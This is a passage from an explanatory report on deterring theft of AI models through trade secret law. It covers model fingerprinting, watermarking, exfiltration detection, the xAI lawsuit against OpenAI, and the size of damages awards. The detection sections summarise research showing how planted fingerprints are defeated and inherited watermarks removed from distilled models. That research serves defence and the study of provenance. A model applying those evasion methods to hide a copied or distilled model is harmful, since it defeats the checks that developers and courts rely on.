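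## Could a theft be detected and proved?

A rival has reason to fear the law only if its victim could notice a theft and then prove in court who was responsible. The chance of getting caught, p in the earlier inequality, is therefore the chance that the victim notices multiplied by the chance that it can then prove liability. These two chances can be very different. xAI discovered within 17 days that one of its engineers had apparently copied confidential files before leaving for OpenAI, but a judge dismissed its lawsuit against OpenAI before either side could examine the other's evidence.

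### Recognising a copied model

A thief could avoid leaving a large, fast transfer in the victim's network records by hiding the weights in the model's ordinary answers to customers. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) estimates that checking those answers would lengthen the theft of a one-terabyte model from about a day to more than 200 days.

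If the thief gets away, the best evidence is the stolen model itself. Every model has a natural fingerprint, a feature that identifies it and anything built from it. This fingerprint comes from the random numbers that training starts with, which differ between companies that train separately and leave traces in the model's weights.

*Independence Tests for Language Models* (Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues, 2025) presents a statistical test of whether two models were trained independently. Many units in a neural network can swap places without changing the model's answers, so separately trained models are unlikely to have their units in the same order. The test measures how similar two models are, then repeatedly shuffles the units of one and measures again. With 999 shuffles, two unrelated models have only a one in a thousand chance of being more alike in their original order than in every shuffled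 version. The test found every related pair among the 210 pairs formed from 21 open-weight models, and it still worked when one model had gone through a lot of further training.

A thief who knows about the test can shuffle the units too. Zhu and colleagues also built a more robust version that works after shuffling, and even after the thief retrains single layers from scratch, but it doesn't give an exact false alarm rate.

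Both versions need the suspect's weights, which a company selling a closed model won't hand over willingly. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) describes a test that only requires querying the suspect model. Language models predict text from late in their training slightly better than text from earlier on. A developer that shuffled its training data can check whether the suspect also better predicts the examples that came later in the developer's training, which wouldn't be expected of an unrelated model. The study covered more than 40 models that had received further training. For all but six, the chance of a false alarm was about one in 100 million or less. However, the test needs the probabilities that the suspect assigns to pieces of text, and many commercial services don't reveal these.

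A developer can also plant a fingerprint by training its model to give odd answers to secret prompts, like the passphrase Banerjee suggested. If an unrelated model would give each odd answer one time in ten, and the answers are independent, its chance of giving the odd answer to all of ten prompts is one in ten billion.

Planted fingerprints often survive further training, but they are much less reliable against someone trying to remove or hide them. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025) attacked ten recent schemes as a thief who runs the model and controls what customers see could. The attacks defeated all ten and left the model useful. A company that had knowingly stolen a frontier model would have the staff to do the same. These studies also used small models. The largest in the study by Kuditipudi and colleagues had 12 billion parameters,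 less than 0.5% of Kimi K3's.

### Recognising a distilled model

Natural fingerprints don't help much against distillation, because the student model normally starts from different random weights than its teacher. Instead, the teacher's developer can put a watermark in the teacher's answers. In one common design, a secret key divides the possible next words into two halves at every step, and the model picks words from one half slightly more often. Readers don't notice, but someone with the key can count how many words come from that half. In a thousand words of text without the watermark, about 500 should, give or take 16, so a count of 600 would be very unlikely to occur by chance.

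A student trained on watermarked answers picks up the same preference. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (Sander, Fernandez and colleagues, 2024) showed that someone with access to the student's weights could detect this with a false alarm chance below one in 100,000, even when only 5% of the student's training text was watermarked. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found that a distiller could remove the inherited watermark by rewording the training text, or by working out the preference and cancelling it when the student answers. With the second method, the student kept what it had learned.

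For now, account records are probably better evidence of distillation than anything in the finished model. Anthropic based its February accusations on patterns of use across thousands of accounts, and the evidence is even clearer when a company signs up under its own name. But the records show only what somebody asked for, so a developer needs a watermark, internal documents or an admission like Musk's to prove that a rival trained on the answers.

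### Accusations from fingerprints and watermarks

In July 2025 an anonymous group calling itself HonestAGI accused Huawei of building its Pangu Pro model from Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-14B. The group's paper, *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs*, compared how widely the weights vary in each layer of the two models. It reported a correlation of 0.927, where 1 would be a perfect match, and concluded that Huawei had adapted Alibaba's model instead of training its own from scratch.

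Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab denied this. It said that Pangu Pro was not based on further training of another company's model, had an innovative design, and was trained on Huawei's own Ascend chips. It also said its developers had followed the licences of any open-source code they used. A reply on GitHub in the Pangu team's name objected that the same method gives high scores for other pairs of models that nobody suspects of copying.

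That objection matters because a correlation of 0.927 means little unless we know how often unrelated models score as high. Models with similar designs and training methods might well have similar patterns across their layers. The test by Zhu and colleagues avoids this problem by comparing each pair of models with shuffled versions of itself. HonestAGI's evidence justified further investigation but didn't prove copying.

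Proof that Huawei had copied Qwen 2.5-14B wouldn't have established theft, because Alibaba had published the model under a licence that lets anyone modify it and use it commercially if they keep certain notices. It would have meant that Huawei had given a false account of its model's origins and had perhaps breached the licence. The accusation was possible only because both companies had published their weights, and a company hiding a real theft would avoid publishing its own.

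In July 2026 the US Treasury Secretary claimed that Chinese models contained American "watermarks". If these were signs in the models' answers, they would point to distillation rather than stolen weights, and they wouldn't necessarily show who did the distilling. Training data contains so much AI-written text that a model can pick up another model's habits, or even its name, without its developer ever using that other model. A secret statistical watermark is much stronger evidence than a familiar turn of phrase, but a model can pick up a watermark this way too.

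A good fingerprint can therefore show that one model descends from another, but not who copied the file, when, or whether the company using it knew it was stolen. This may not matter much for weights, since there is hardly any innocent way to have them. If insights were stolen instead, the plaintiff usually has no fingerprint and has to prove what people knew.

### The engineer who left xAI

Xuechen Li joined xAI in February 2024 as one of its first twenty or so engineers and helped train its Grok models. According to xAI's *Complaint* (2025), Li sold about $7 million of company shares in the summer of 2025. On 25 July, the day the last of the money arrived, he allegedly renamed and compressed confidential files, copied them from his work laptop to personal storage, and deleted his browser history and system logs. He resigned three days later to join OpenAI. On his last day he signed a statement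 that he had returned everything.

xAI found the copying on 11 August, in a routine review of logs from software that looks for data leaving the company. It says that Li admitted taking the files at two meetings, with his lawyer present, and in a handwritten note. It also says that he changed the password to the most important account after receiving its demand letter, and then couldn't remember the new one. Li has denied wrongdoing, according to Claims Journal's *Judge Dismisses Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI* (2026). The FBI searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued him, according to Beck Reed Riden's *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, written by a lawyer at the firm.

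xAI got a quick result against Li himself. On 2 September, five days after it sued, Judge Rita Lin barred him from any generative AI work at OpenAI or another competitor until xAI had confirmed the deletion of its files, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025). OpenAI withdrew its job offer, so Li never worked there.

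### What xAI had to show about OpenAI

Later that month xAI sued OpenAI, which had recruited eight xAI employees around the same time. To win, xAI had to connect OpenAI itself to the secrets. It could show that OpenAI had acquired, disclosed or used them, or had encouraged the employees to take them. It could also show that the employees had used them in their new jobs for OpenAI's benefit, because an employer can be liable for what its staff do at work even if it has forbidden it.

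The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Questions for Hearing* (2026) set out Lin's provisional views on each of the eight employees. Li had never worked at OpenAI. Another engineer, Jimmy Fraiture, had allegedly copied source code to a personal device the day after accepting OpenAI's offer, but xAI had no facts suggesting that he used it at OpenAI. A finance executive had reacted with hostility when asked to certify that he had kept nothing, but Lin thought a departing employee might do that for many reasons. Another employee had tried and failed to open an xAI document. Two had shared information with an unnamed third party, and xAI didn't accuse the last two of anything specific.

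The best evidence against OpenAI was that Li and Fraiture had been in touch with the same recruiter over Signal, an encrypted messaging app, around the time they copied the files. The recruiter had replied "nw!" to a message from Li whose contents are unknown. Lin didn't think this showed that OpenAI had encouraged a theft. She dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026 but let xAI amend it. "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself," she wrote, according to the Daily Journal's *xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI dismissed with leave to amend* (2026).

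xAI's lawyers had argued that they couldn't get such evidence without discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which each side must hand over documents. But a plaintiff reaches discovery only if its complaint already describes facts that make its claim plausible. xAI then asked for a six-month pause to gather evidence from other litigation. Lin refused in March, on the grounds that xAI should have investigated before it sued, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026).

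### The presentation

The amended complaint focused on a presentation that Li gave to OpenAI's engineers while it was recruiting him. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion to Dismiss Without Leave to Amend*, xAI alleged that OpenAI wanted Li for his expertise in reinforcement learning, an area where OpenAI was behind. OpenAI had asked him to present a past project, as it usually does with candidates. His slides allegedly included xAI's training recipes, the methods that had worked best, and problems it had run into. The first page was marked "confidential material".

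Lin rejected the claim on 15 June 2026. She reasoned that asking candidates about their past work is routine in hiring, and that xAI had no facts showing that OpenAI had asked for anything secret. If the question alone were enough to support a claim, employers could face a lawsuit whenever they asked it.

OpenAI's continued interest in Li after the presentation might have counted against it, but only if its engineers knew or should have known that they had heard trade secrets. Lin found that xAI hadn't shown this. It wasn't clear how much detail Li had given, or whether he had displayed the slides. The interviewers might have thought that "confidential" referred to Li's agreement with OpenAI to keep the recruitment quiet, or that the information was sensitive without being a trade secret. Lin contrasted this with a case involving the drug company Genentech, in which the defendant had allegedly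 received a report with Genentech's name and "Internal Only" on the cover, along with a warning not to show it to anyone.

Li had refused to say in the other lawsuit whether he had shared secrets with OpenAI, citing his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. A judge in a civil case may sometimes hold that silence against the person. Lin answered that even if Li had shared secrets, this wouldn't show that OpenAI knew what they were.

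She also gave a reason that applies well beyond Li's slides. She read the Defend Trade Secrets Act as requiring active conduct to acquire a trade secret, so a company that merely hears or receives one hasn't misappropriated it. On that reading, even if OpenAI had recognised the secrets, it wouldn't have misappropriated them unless it had sought them out, disclosed them or used them.

This gives companies an uncomfortable incentive to ask broad questions and not look too closely at the answers. But xAI caused some of its own trouble by describing the slides page by page without filing a copy, which might have settled how detailed they were. The ruling means only that xAI's allegations, even if true, weren't enough. It doesn't establish that OpenAI learned nothing from Li, and nobody has searched OpenAI's systems for xAI's methods.

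Lin dismissed the case with prejudice, so xAI can't file the same claim again. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, according to MLex's *xAI appealing dismissal of trade-secret lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI has asked Lin to make xAI pay more than $1 million of OpenAI's legal costs, which would require her to find that xAI sued in bad faith, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants its legal fees from xAI, while Apple comes for OpenAI*.

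Apple's lawsuit against OpenAI contains the kind of allegation that xAI lacked. Apple alleges that OpenAI's chief hardware officer, Tang Tan, told Apple employees to bring digital designs and prototypes to their interviews for "show and tell". OpenAI says it has no interest in other companies' secrets. If Apple can support its claim, the case would be about what a senior OpenAI manager asked for as well as what recruits brought.

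### Proving that a rival used an insight

If xAI had reached a trial, it would still have needed evidence of what OpenAI did with the secrets. Waymo had the same difficulty in its case against Uber. Such evidence is even harder to find with AI models, because even the developer can't fully explain how its model works, so an outsider can hardly trace an ability to one stolen method.

Courts accept circumstantial evidence. Beck Reed Riden describes a dispute between two self-driving car companies, WeRide and AllRide, in which the judge relied partly on how quickly AllRide had developed its technology. AllRide had shown advanced driving abilities ten weeks after a former WeRide employee left, which WeRide's expert considered impossible without the stolen code. AllRide had also put its radar in the same unusual place on the roof as WeRide. In another case, Autodesk pointed out that a competitor's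 software had the same peculiar bugs as its own.

Such evidence would be much weaker against a frontier developer. AllRide was a new company with no history of its own, whereas OpenAI and Google release better models several times a year, so a better model from either would be less suspicious. Stolen source code might still be identifiable by its bugs. But a competitor that learned only which training method works best would write its own code and train its own weights, so there would be no copied bugs to find.

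The most likely source of proof is the accused company's internal records. A message in which an engineer attributes an idea to a former employer would be damaging, and so would evidence that a project suddenly skipped months of failed experiments. But the victim sees these records only if its case survives the stage at which xAI's case failed.

### Why hiring is the lawful route

California law makes it unusually easy for a company to gain a rival's knowledge by hiring its employees. Section 16600 of the state's Business and Professions Code voids contracts that stop someone from working in a lawful profession or business, with a few exceptions such as the sale of a company. AI developers there generally can't enforce noncompete agreements, in which employees promise not to join a competitor for some time after leaving. Since 2024, the state has also prohibited employers from trying to enforce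 noncompetes that employees signed in other states.

In some other states, a company can seek a similar result under the doctrine of inevitable disclosure by arguing that a former employee's new job is so like the old one that he or she can't help using the company's secrets. In *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), the Seventh Circuit accepted this argument and upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a job at Quaker for about five months. California rejects the doctrine. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a California court reasoned that the doctrine would turn a promise of secrecy into a noncompete agreement the employee had never signed, as Beck Reed Riden explains.

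A researcher who moves from xAI to OpenAI is still forbidden to reveal xAI's secrets, but nobody can exactly separate a secret method from a good researcher's judgement. Someone who has seen an experiment fail won't suggest running it again, and can hardly be expected to ignore the result. The new employer benefits without receiving a document or asking an improper question.

### What careful employers do

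Companies that hire from rivals take precautions to protect both the recruit and themselves. *Protecting Trade Secrets in the AI Sector*, a note by Fenwick lawyers Counihan, Damm and Solowiejczyk, advises AI companies to set clear rules for people who join from competitors, and to have them certify that they don't have a former employer's confidential information. The manager who went from Waymo to Uber had signed such promises. Lin's ruling suggests further precautions, such as telling candidates in writing to leave out anything confidential, asking to see their slides beforehand, and stopping an interview if a rival's internal document appears on the screen.

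These steps are inexpensive and probably prevent careless leaks, but they are less likely to stop a recruit who is determined to bring files. By xAI's account, Li signed a false statement while the files were in his personal storage, and someone willing to lie to an old employer may well lie to a new one. A signed certificate also protects the company, which can show it to a judge as evidence that it neither wanted nor knew about the secrets. The certificate may therefore make a theft slightly less likely and the company's liability harder to prove. Withdrawing an offer, as OpenAI did with Li, is a stronger sign that an employer doesn't want the files, though a court had already barred Li from the work when OpenAI withdrew its offer.

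### The odds for each kind of taking

| What the rival takes | How the victim might notice | What could link it to the rival | Main difficulty in court |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Transfer records; a product that responds to planted prompts | A comparison of the two weights files | Finding enough evidence from outside to get access to the rival's file |
| An insight in someone's head | A whistleblower, or a suspiciously familiar product | Internal messages, labelled documents, implausibly fast progress | Showing that the company sought or used a specific secret |
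| Outputs, for distillation | Unusual patterns of use | Account and payment records; a watermark; an admission | Finding a law that the rival has clearly broken |

Fingerprints would help most at the stage where xAI lost. Lin wanted facts that tended to rule out an innocent explanation. If a competitor's product gave ten planted answers, that would meet her requirement and should be enough to persuade a judge to let experts compare the weights. A company whose insight was stolen has no similar test to run before it sues.

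Suppose a developer has a 60% chance of noticing the theft of its weights and then a 70% chance of proving it. That makes p 42%, far above the 9% at which stealing stopped being profitable for the company in the earlier example. If the chances for an insight are 20% and 10%, p is only 2%, and the same company could expect to profit from taking one. These percentages are guesses, but p for an insight would have to be more than four times higher to change the result. For distillation through a company's own accounts, p could be higher than for weights and still deter nobody, because the usual penalty is a closed account.

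## Do the penalties outweigh what a stolen model is worth?

A court can make a company that steals a rival's weights hand over its profits, pay twice that amount as punishment and stop using the model, and the managers involved can go to prison. On paper, these penalties easily outweigh the profit from a model worth a few billion dollars if the victim has a fair chance of proving the theft. But defendants have so far paid only a small part of the largest awards. And if a theft could win a lead worth hundreds of billions, no fine could match it, because a court can't collect more than the company has.

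### What a court can order

Under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, the victim can recover its own losses, plus any profit the thief made that those losses don't already cover. It can instead ask for a reasonable royalty, which is roughly what the thief would have paid for a licence. If the theft was wilful and malicious, the judge can add exemplary damages (meant as punishment) of up to twice that sum, and make the thief pay the victim's legal fees. The victim has three years to sue from when it discovered the theft, or should have, according to the statute's text as published by WIPO, the UN's intellectual property agency. The three years therefore don't start while a theft stays well hidden.

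In extraordinary circumstances, a judge can send federal officers to seize property without warning its holder, if the holder would otherwise hide or destroy it. Such a seizure would work better against an engineer with a portable drive than against a rival's data centre, because under the act judges must seize as little as possible and avoid interrupting legitimate business.

In a criminal case, an individual who steals a trade secret faces up to ten years in prison for each offence. An organisation faces a fine of up to $5 million or three times the secret's value to it, whichever is greater. That value includes the research costs it avoided, so if a model would have cost $500 million to develop, the maximum fine is at least $1.5 billion. For economic espionage, individuals face up to 15 years in prison and a $5 million fine, and organisations face a fine of up to $10 million or three times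 the secret's value, whichever is greater. The Congressional Research Service's *Stealing Trade Secrets and Economic Espionage* adds that the fine for any federal crime can instead reach twice the gain or loss the crime caused.

Anyone who receives or possesses a secret knowing it was stolen commits the same offence as the thief. Managers who knowingly accepted a rival's stolen weights from a new recruit could therefore go to prison for as long as the recruit.

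### What became of three large awards

Hytera, a Chinese maker of two-way radios, struggled to develop products that could compete with Motorola's. It hired three Motorola engineers, who downloaded thousands of files before they left, and then launched radios that worked just like Motorola's, according to the Stanford Copyright and Fair Use Center's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd* (2024). Motorola sued in 2017. In 2020 a jury awarded it $764.6 million, which the trial court later cut to $543.7 million.

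In 2024 the Seventh Circuit upheld $407.4 million of this for trade secret theft and told the trial court to reduce the remaining $136.3 million, which was for copyright infringement. The trial court still hadn't settled the copyright figure by August 2026, according to The Critical Communications Review's *Motorola Solutions Recovers $232 Million From Hytera* (2026). By that July, Hytera had paid $232 million towards the judgment. (Jiemian News' *Hytera ordered to pay $50 million in US trade secret case* gives a higher figure, $258 million by January.)

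Motorola has had trouble collecting the money. Hytera's two American subsidiaries went bankrupt in 2020. In August 2025 a judge held Hytera in contempt for selling another subsidiary for €75.5 million while it owed Motorola $489 million and was under an order not to transfer assets, according to Law360's *Motorola Solutions, Inc. et al v. Hytera Communications Corporation Ltd. et al*.

Prosecutors also brought a criminal case against Hytera, and in March 2026 a judge fined it $50 million for conspiring to steal Motorola's trade secrets. Bott (2026) reported in *Hytera Fined $50M For Stealing Motorola Trade Secrets* that the judge rejected more than $290 million in restitution because Hytera's payments in the civil case offset what it owed. Hytera has until the end of 2029 to pay the fine.

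Appian and Pegasystems (Pega) are American business software companies. In 2012 Pega hired a consultant, Youyong Zou, who had access to Appian's software through another job. According to Andrews (2026), in *Appian-Pega lawsuit gets Fairfax retrial*, Pega called Zou its Appian "spy" in internal messages, and its leaders spent hours removing his name from videos he had made for them. Zou lost his access in 2014, but Pega kept trying to get into Appian's systems until Appian found out in 2020. Pega says everything it saw through Zou was public.

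A Virginia jury awarded Appian $2.036 billion against Pegasystems (Pega) in 2022, but an appeals court overturned the verdict in 2024, and the state's Supreme Court agreed in January 2026. The evidence was strong enough to support a finding of theft, according to the University of Richmond's *Appian Corporation v. Pegasystems* (2026). But the trial judge had wrongly told the jury that Pega had to prove which of its sales didn't come from Appian's secrets, and had kept Pega from properly presenting its defence on damages. The parties now face a new trial, and Pega owes nothing unless it loses again.

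In the third case, the oil company Phillips 66 considered buying Propel Fuels, a small Californian seller of renewable diesel. Propel signed a confidentiality agreement in 2017 and opened its records. Phillips 66 staff accessed the data more than 6,300 times, and one executive wrote that the company was "buying a ten-year head start in renewables". Phillips 66 called off the deal on a Friday in August 2018 and notified California's regulators the following Monday that it planned to enter the market itself. The team that had studied Propel then built the new business, partly from spreadsheets that still contained Propel's data.

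A jury found in October 2024 that Phillips 66 had gained $604.9 million from Propel's secrets and had acted wilfully and maliciously. Propel asked for another $1.2 billion as punishment, the most that California law allows. In the Alameda County Superior Court's *Order re Exemplary Damages; Interest; and Case Management Issues* (2025), Judge Michael Markman decided that this "would go too far" and instead awarded $195 million. That was three times Phillips 66's offer for Propel, which was $65 million including incentives for Propel's managers.

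With interest, the judgment came to $833 million. Phillips 66 denies wrongdoing and appealed in November 2025, according to *Contingencies and Commitments* (2026), part of its annual report.

| Case | Sued | Jury's award | Latest position | Paid on the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motorola v. Hytera | 2017 | $764.6 million (2020) | $407.4 million upheld for trade secrets; copyright damages undecided | $232 million by July 2026 |
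| Appian v. Pegasystems | 2020 | $2.036 billion (2022) | Overturned; new trial ordered | Nothing |
| Propel v. Phillips 66 | 2022 | $604.9 million (2024) | $833 million with exemplary damages and interest; on appeal | Nothing by the end of 2025 |

The three juries awarded about $3.4 billion, and the defendants had paid about 7% of it. Phillips 66 may still have to pay in full, and Pega could lose again.

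Other large awards have had mixed results on appeal. In 2026 the Supreme Court declined to hear a challenge to a $168 million judgment against Tata Consultancy Services, according to Law360's *Supreme Court Skips Challenge To $168M Trade Secret Award*. Law360's *9th Circ. Erases Comet's $40M Trade Secret Verdict* reports that the Ninth Circuit threw out Comet's verdict against XP Power and ordered a new trial because the trial judge had made XP Power prove that it could have discovered the secrets lawfully. In both that case and Appian's, the error was about which side had to prove what. A company that loses at trial can therefore still delay payment for years.

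The Pega and Phillips 66 cases also suggest that respectable American firms sometimes take each other's secrets, even when they have plenty to lose. Juries found against both companies, but neither did anything as blatant as copying a rival's finished product. Phillips 66 received Propel's data legitimately before misusing it, and Pega looked at software that Appian's customers could also see.

### How much deterrence the money buys

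Making a thief give up its profit isn't much of a deterrent by itself, because the thief keeps everything if it escapes and ends up roughly where it started if it gets caught. Markman made a similar point when he called the jury's award against Phillips 66 enormous but not punitive.

The extra loss, L in the earlier inequality, is what deters theft. If L is k times the gain, stealing is profitable on average when the chance of getting caught is below 1 / (1 + k).

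| What the thief pays | Extra loss as a multiple of the gain (k) | Stealing pays if the chance of getting caught is below |
|---|---|---|
| Its gain only | 0 | 100% |
| Its gain, plus exemplary damages in the same proportion as Phillips 66 | 0.32 | 76% |
| Its gain, plus the maximum exemplary damages | 2 | 33% |
| All of that, plus the maximum criminal fine | 5 | 17% |

These figures hold only if the courts measure the gain correctly, the secret is worth exactly that much to the thief, and the thief pays in full. They exclude legal fees, prison and lost customers. In the earlier example with the 9% threshold, the company lost ten times what it stood to gain. The heaviest financial penalties in the table are only half that, so customers, investors and staff would have to impose the rest.

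If a developer has a 42% chance of noticing and proving the theft of its weights, as guessed in the last section, the maximum exemplary damages would deter a company that cares only about money, but damages in the proportion imposed on Phillips 66 would not. Markman was confident that his award would make public companies treat smaller partners fairly. He considered how much Phillips 66 could afford, but he didn't discuss in the order how often companies get away with similar misconduct.

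Phillips 66 could afford the judgment, which was less than 3% of its net worth of $31.7 billion and about 12% of a year's profit. The judgment was also nearly thirteen times the $65 million that Phillips 66 had offered for Propel. Markman suggested that the company should probably have bought Propel instead.

Delay makes the penalties even lighter. In Propel's case, interest ran only from the verdict, which came six years after Phillips 66 ended the talks. A company that earns 10% a year on its money needs to set aside 56 cents now to pay a dollar in six years.

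A court would have to decide how much of the thief's income came from the theft. According to Faegre Drinker's *Trade Secret Remedies After Motorola Solutions, Inc. v. Hytera Communications Corp. Ltd*, under federal law the Seventh Circuit requires the victim to prove only which sales the theft caused, and the thief must then show which part of them had other causes. Virginia leaves the whole burden of proof on the victim. The difference matters little if a company just sells access to stolen weights, since customers would be paying mostly for the stolen model. It matters much more for a stolen training method, which might account for anywhere from a tenth to a half of an improvement in the thief's model.

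Whether these penalties exceed the value of a stolen model depends on how one measures that value. Toner put the cost of training a leading model at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Hytera and Phillips 66 each owe about that much or more, so a company that stole a model only to save on training would be taking a foolish risk. But investors valued OpenAI at $500 billion in an October 2025 share sale, and even the $2 billion that the jury awarded to Appian is only 0.4% of that.

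The valuation is a poor estimate of what a thief would gain, because it includes OpenAI's staff, customers and future models, while a thief would get only one model. Past awards also don't limit future ones. If a jury thought a thief had earned $10 billion from a stolen model, it could award that amount, and the judge could triple it.

### Why an order to stop can cost more than damages

Damages mostly concern what a thief has already earned, while an injunction takes away its expected future earnings. Suppose a company has made $1 billion from a stolen model when the case ends, and expects to make another $5 billion from the model and the products it has built on it. If the victim's own losses were no larger than the thief's gain, the maximum damages would be $3 billion. An injunction would cost the company the other $5 billion, so the victim could demand almost that much to let it continue.

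The ban could also come years before the damages. A victim that moves quickly can get a court order within months, as Waymo did against Uber.

But the act makes an exception that could help a large thief. If exceptional circumstances would make a ban unfair, the judge may let the thief keep using the secret and pay a royalty. A company whose stolen model ran in thousands of hospitals and banks could argue that a sudden ban would hurt innocent people, and its argument would be stronger than that of a small thief with few customers.

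Courts also find it hard to ban everything that grew out of the theft. In 2022, two years after the verdict, a court ordered Hytera to pay royalties on one newer line of radios. No ruling covered the next line until 2025. Hytera has reported owing about $116 million on that line and has appealed. A thief could similarly use a stolen model to help build a successor and then delete the original. The victim would have to show that the successor still depended on stolen secrets.

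### When the prize is larger than the company

Lawyers call people judgment-proof if they can't pay what a court orders. Steven Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, analysed the effects in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986). If a factory worth $1 million could cause $10 million of damage in an accident, the owner can lose only $1 million, so will spend too little on safety. Shavell was writing about accidents, but the same reasoning applies to deliberate theft.

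For ordinary amounts, the penalty grows in proportion to the gain, so the threshold doesn't change. For a company worth $200 billion that faces the heaviest penalties in the table, five times its gain, the threshold is 17% whether it would gain $2 billion or $40 billion. Above $40 billion, the company can't pay the full penalty, so the threshold rises. It reaches 33% for a gain of $100 billion and 83% for a gain of $1 trillion.

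In the earlier example, a company stood to gain $2 billion or lose $20 billion, which gave the threshold of about 9%. If a second company stands to gain $200 billion and has $200 billion to lose, getting caught means giving up the gain and everything else it has, so its threshold is 200/400, or 50%. With a 42% chance of getting caught, the first company can expect to lose $7.2 billion by stealing, and the second can expect to make $32 billion. Restoring the 9% threshold would take a loss of $2 trillion on top of the forfeited gain, which is ten times what the second company is worth.

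Only a model that greatly speeds up AI research seems likely to be worth $200 billion to a thief. But the penalties can fail to deter theft if managers merely believe that a model is worth that much, and many people in the industry expect AI to become extremely valuable. Toner told the senators that the heads of frontier companies say they will probably build AI as capable as human experts within two to five years.

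### Bans, governments and prison

Even when a fine can't work, a court can order the thief to stop using the model, which would keep it from earning the $200 billion if that gain lies in the future. The example already assumes that a company loses its whole gain when caught, so a ban makes that assumption more realistic without raising the penalty. A ban would change the result only if the victim could get it so reliably that p rose above 50%, or if the company knew in advance that it couldn't keep the model long enough to profit from it.

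Governments might also do more than the trade secret statutes require, for example by cancelling the thief's government contracts. They would have a strong reason to act if the model mattered to national security, but they might be reluctant to shut down one of the country's leading AI developers, especially if its foreign rivals would benefit. A government can also reduce a punishment, as Trump did when he pardoned Levandowski.

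The best reply is that companies act through managers, who can be imprisoned for years however much money the company has. Linwei Ding, the former Google engineer who copied files about the company's AI data centres, is the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act, according to Toner. Information Age's *Google engineer guilty of stealing AI secrets* reports that Ding downloaded the files to a personal computer two weeks before resigning. Prosecutors brought charges about three months later.

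The seven counts of trade secret theft each carry up to ten years in prison. The seven counts of economic espionage, which the judge threw out in August, carried up to 15 years each, according to the US Department of Justice. That ruling cut the maximum possible sentence from 175 years to 70, though judges rarely impose anything close to such totals. After the verdict, the judge let Ding stay out of custody until sentencing, according to Bloomberg Government's *Ex-Google Worker Guilty of Stealing AI Tech for Chinese Firm*.

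Ding's case shows that engineers who copy AI secrets run a real risk, but the jury convicted an individual, not a company. There is less evidence about the risk to managers. According to The Washington Times (2026), prosecutors charged seven Hytera employees in 2021, and one has pleaded guilty while six remain at large. Appian and Propel brought civil cases, so nobody could go to prison.

How well prison deters managers also depends on how much of the company they own. In the $200 billion example, an executive with 0.01% of the shares would gain $20 million from a successful theft and lose shares worth $20 million if the company were ruined. Suppose the executive considers prison and disgrace as bad as losing another $100 million. The theft is then worth the risk only if the chance of getting caught is below 20/140, or 14%, so the executive should refuse if the chance is 42%.

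A founder with 10% of the shares would gain or lose $20 billion. If the founder also valued staying out of prison at $100 million, the threshold would be just under 50%, almost the same as the company's. But someone that rich might pay far more to stay free. If the founder would give up $20 billion to avoid prison, the threshold would fall to 33%, and the founder should refuse as well.

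## Does stricter law change what companies do?

The calculations so far assume that managers weigh what they could gain from a theft against what they could lose. If they do, companies should steal less when the law gets stricter. Nobody has measured whether this happens, either for AI models or for trade secrets in general. Economists have found that such laws affect research spending, patents and job changes. Criminologists have found little evidence that harsher penalties alone deter corporate crime.

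### Why nobody has counted the thefts

Counting known thefts before and after a change in the law is an unreliable way to measure the law's effect, because the change can also affect how many thefts victims discover. Suppose companies steal 100 secrets a year and victims discover 10% of them. A new law then halves the number of thefts, but it also makes suing easier, so victims look harder and discover 20%. The number of known thefts stays at 10 a year, even though the actual number has fallen from 100 to 50.

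The number of lawsuits is no better as a measure of theft. Owners filed a record 1,552 trade secret cases in US federal courts in 2025, 20% more than the year before, according to CRA's *Trade Secret Litigation Watch* (2026). AI-related cases also increased. Companies may be stealing more, or owners may just be using the Defend Trade Secrets Act more.

Economists have therefore studied lawful activities that they can count. US states changed their laws at different times, so researchers can compare a state that changed its law with states that kept their old rules over the same years. If patents fall by 2% in a state with a new law and rise by 3% elsewhere, the estimated effect is a fall of about 5%. The method can mislead if something else happened in that state at the same time, such as a slump in its main industry.

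### Laws that protect secrets

The largest change in state law was the Uniform Trade Secrets Act, a model statute from 1979. Wang (2023) counted 48 states that had adopted it. Png (2017), in *Law and Innovation*, built an index of how well the law protected secrets and compared it with companies' research spending between 1979 and 1998. Adoption of the act was associated with 3.1% more research spending by the average company in computers and office equipment, and 3.2% more in pharmaceuticals. Research spending by makers of soap and industrial machinery did not change significantly.

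We would expect this if companies in research-heavy industries trusted the courts to protect their discoveries. But they could have felt safer even if they lost just as many secrets as before.

Technology spillovers, which occur when one company's research helps others, are closer to theft. In *Did the Defend Trade Secrets Act Spur the Reliance on Trade Secrets?*, Hussinger (2026) cites Wang's study of spillovers as evidence that stronger protection limits them. However, companies also learn from each other by hiring, collaborating and taking products apart, so fewer spillovers may not mean fewer thefts.

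Stronger protection also gives companies a reason to keep inventions secret instead of patenting them. Png's *Secrecy and Patents* (2017) found that manufacturers had 38.6% fewer patents one year after the uniform act. Ganglmair and Reimers's *Visibility of Technology and Cumulative Innovation* (2024) found that the act disproportionately reduced patents on processes. A company can use a process, such as a method for training an AI model, without showing it to anyone.

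Hussinger tested whether the federal act of 2016 also made companies rely more on secrecy. The act applied in every state at once, so Hussinger compared industries instead of states. In some, many companies already reported having trade secrets, and in others, few did. The data came from the annual filings of 7,590 listed American companies from 2011 to 2023. After the act, reports of trade secrets increased more in the industries where they had already been common.

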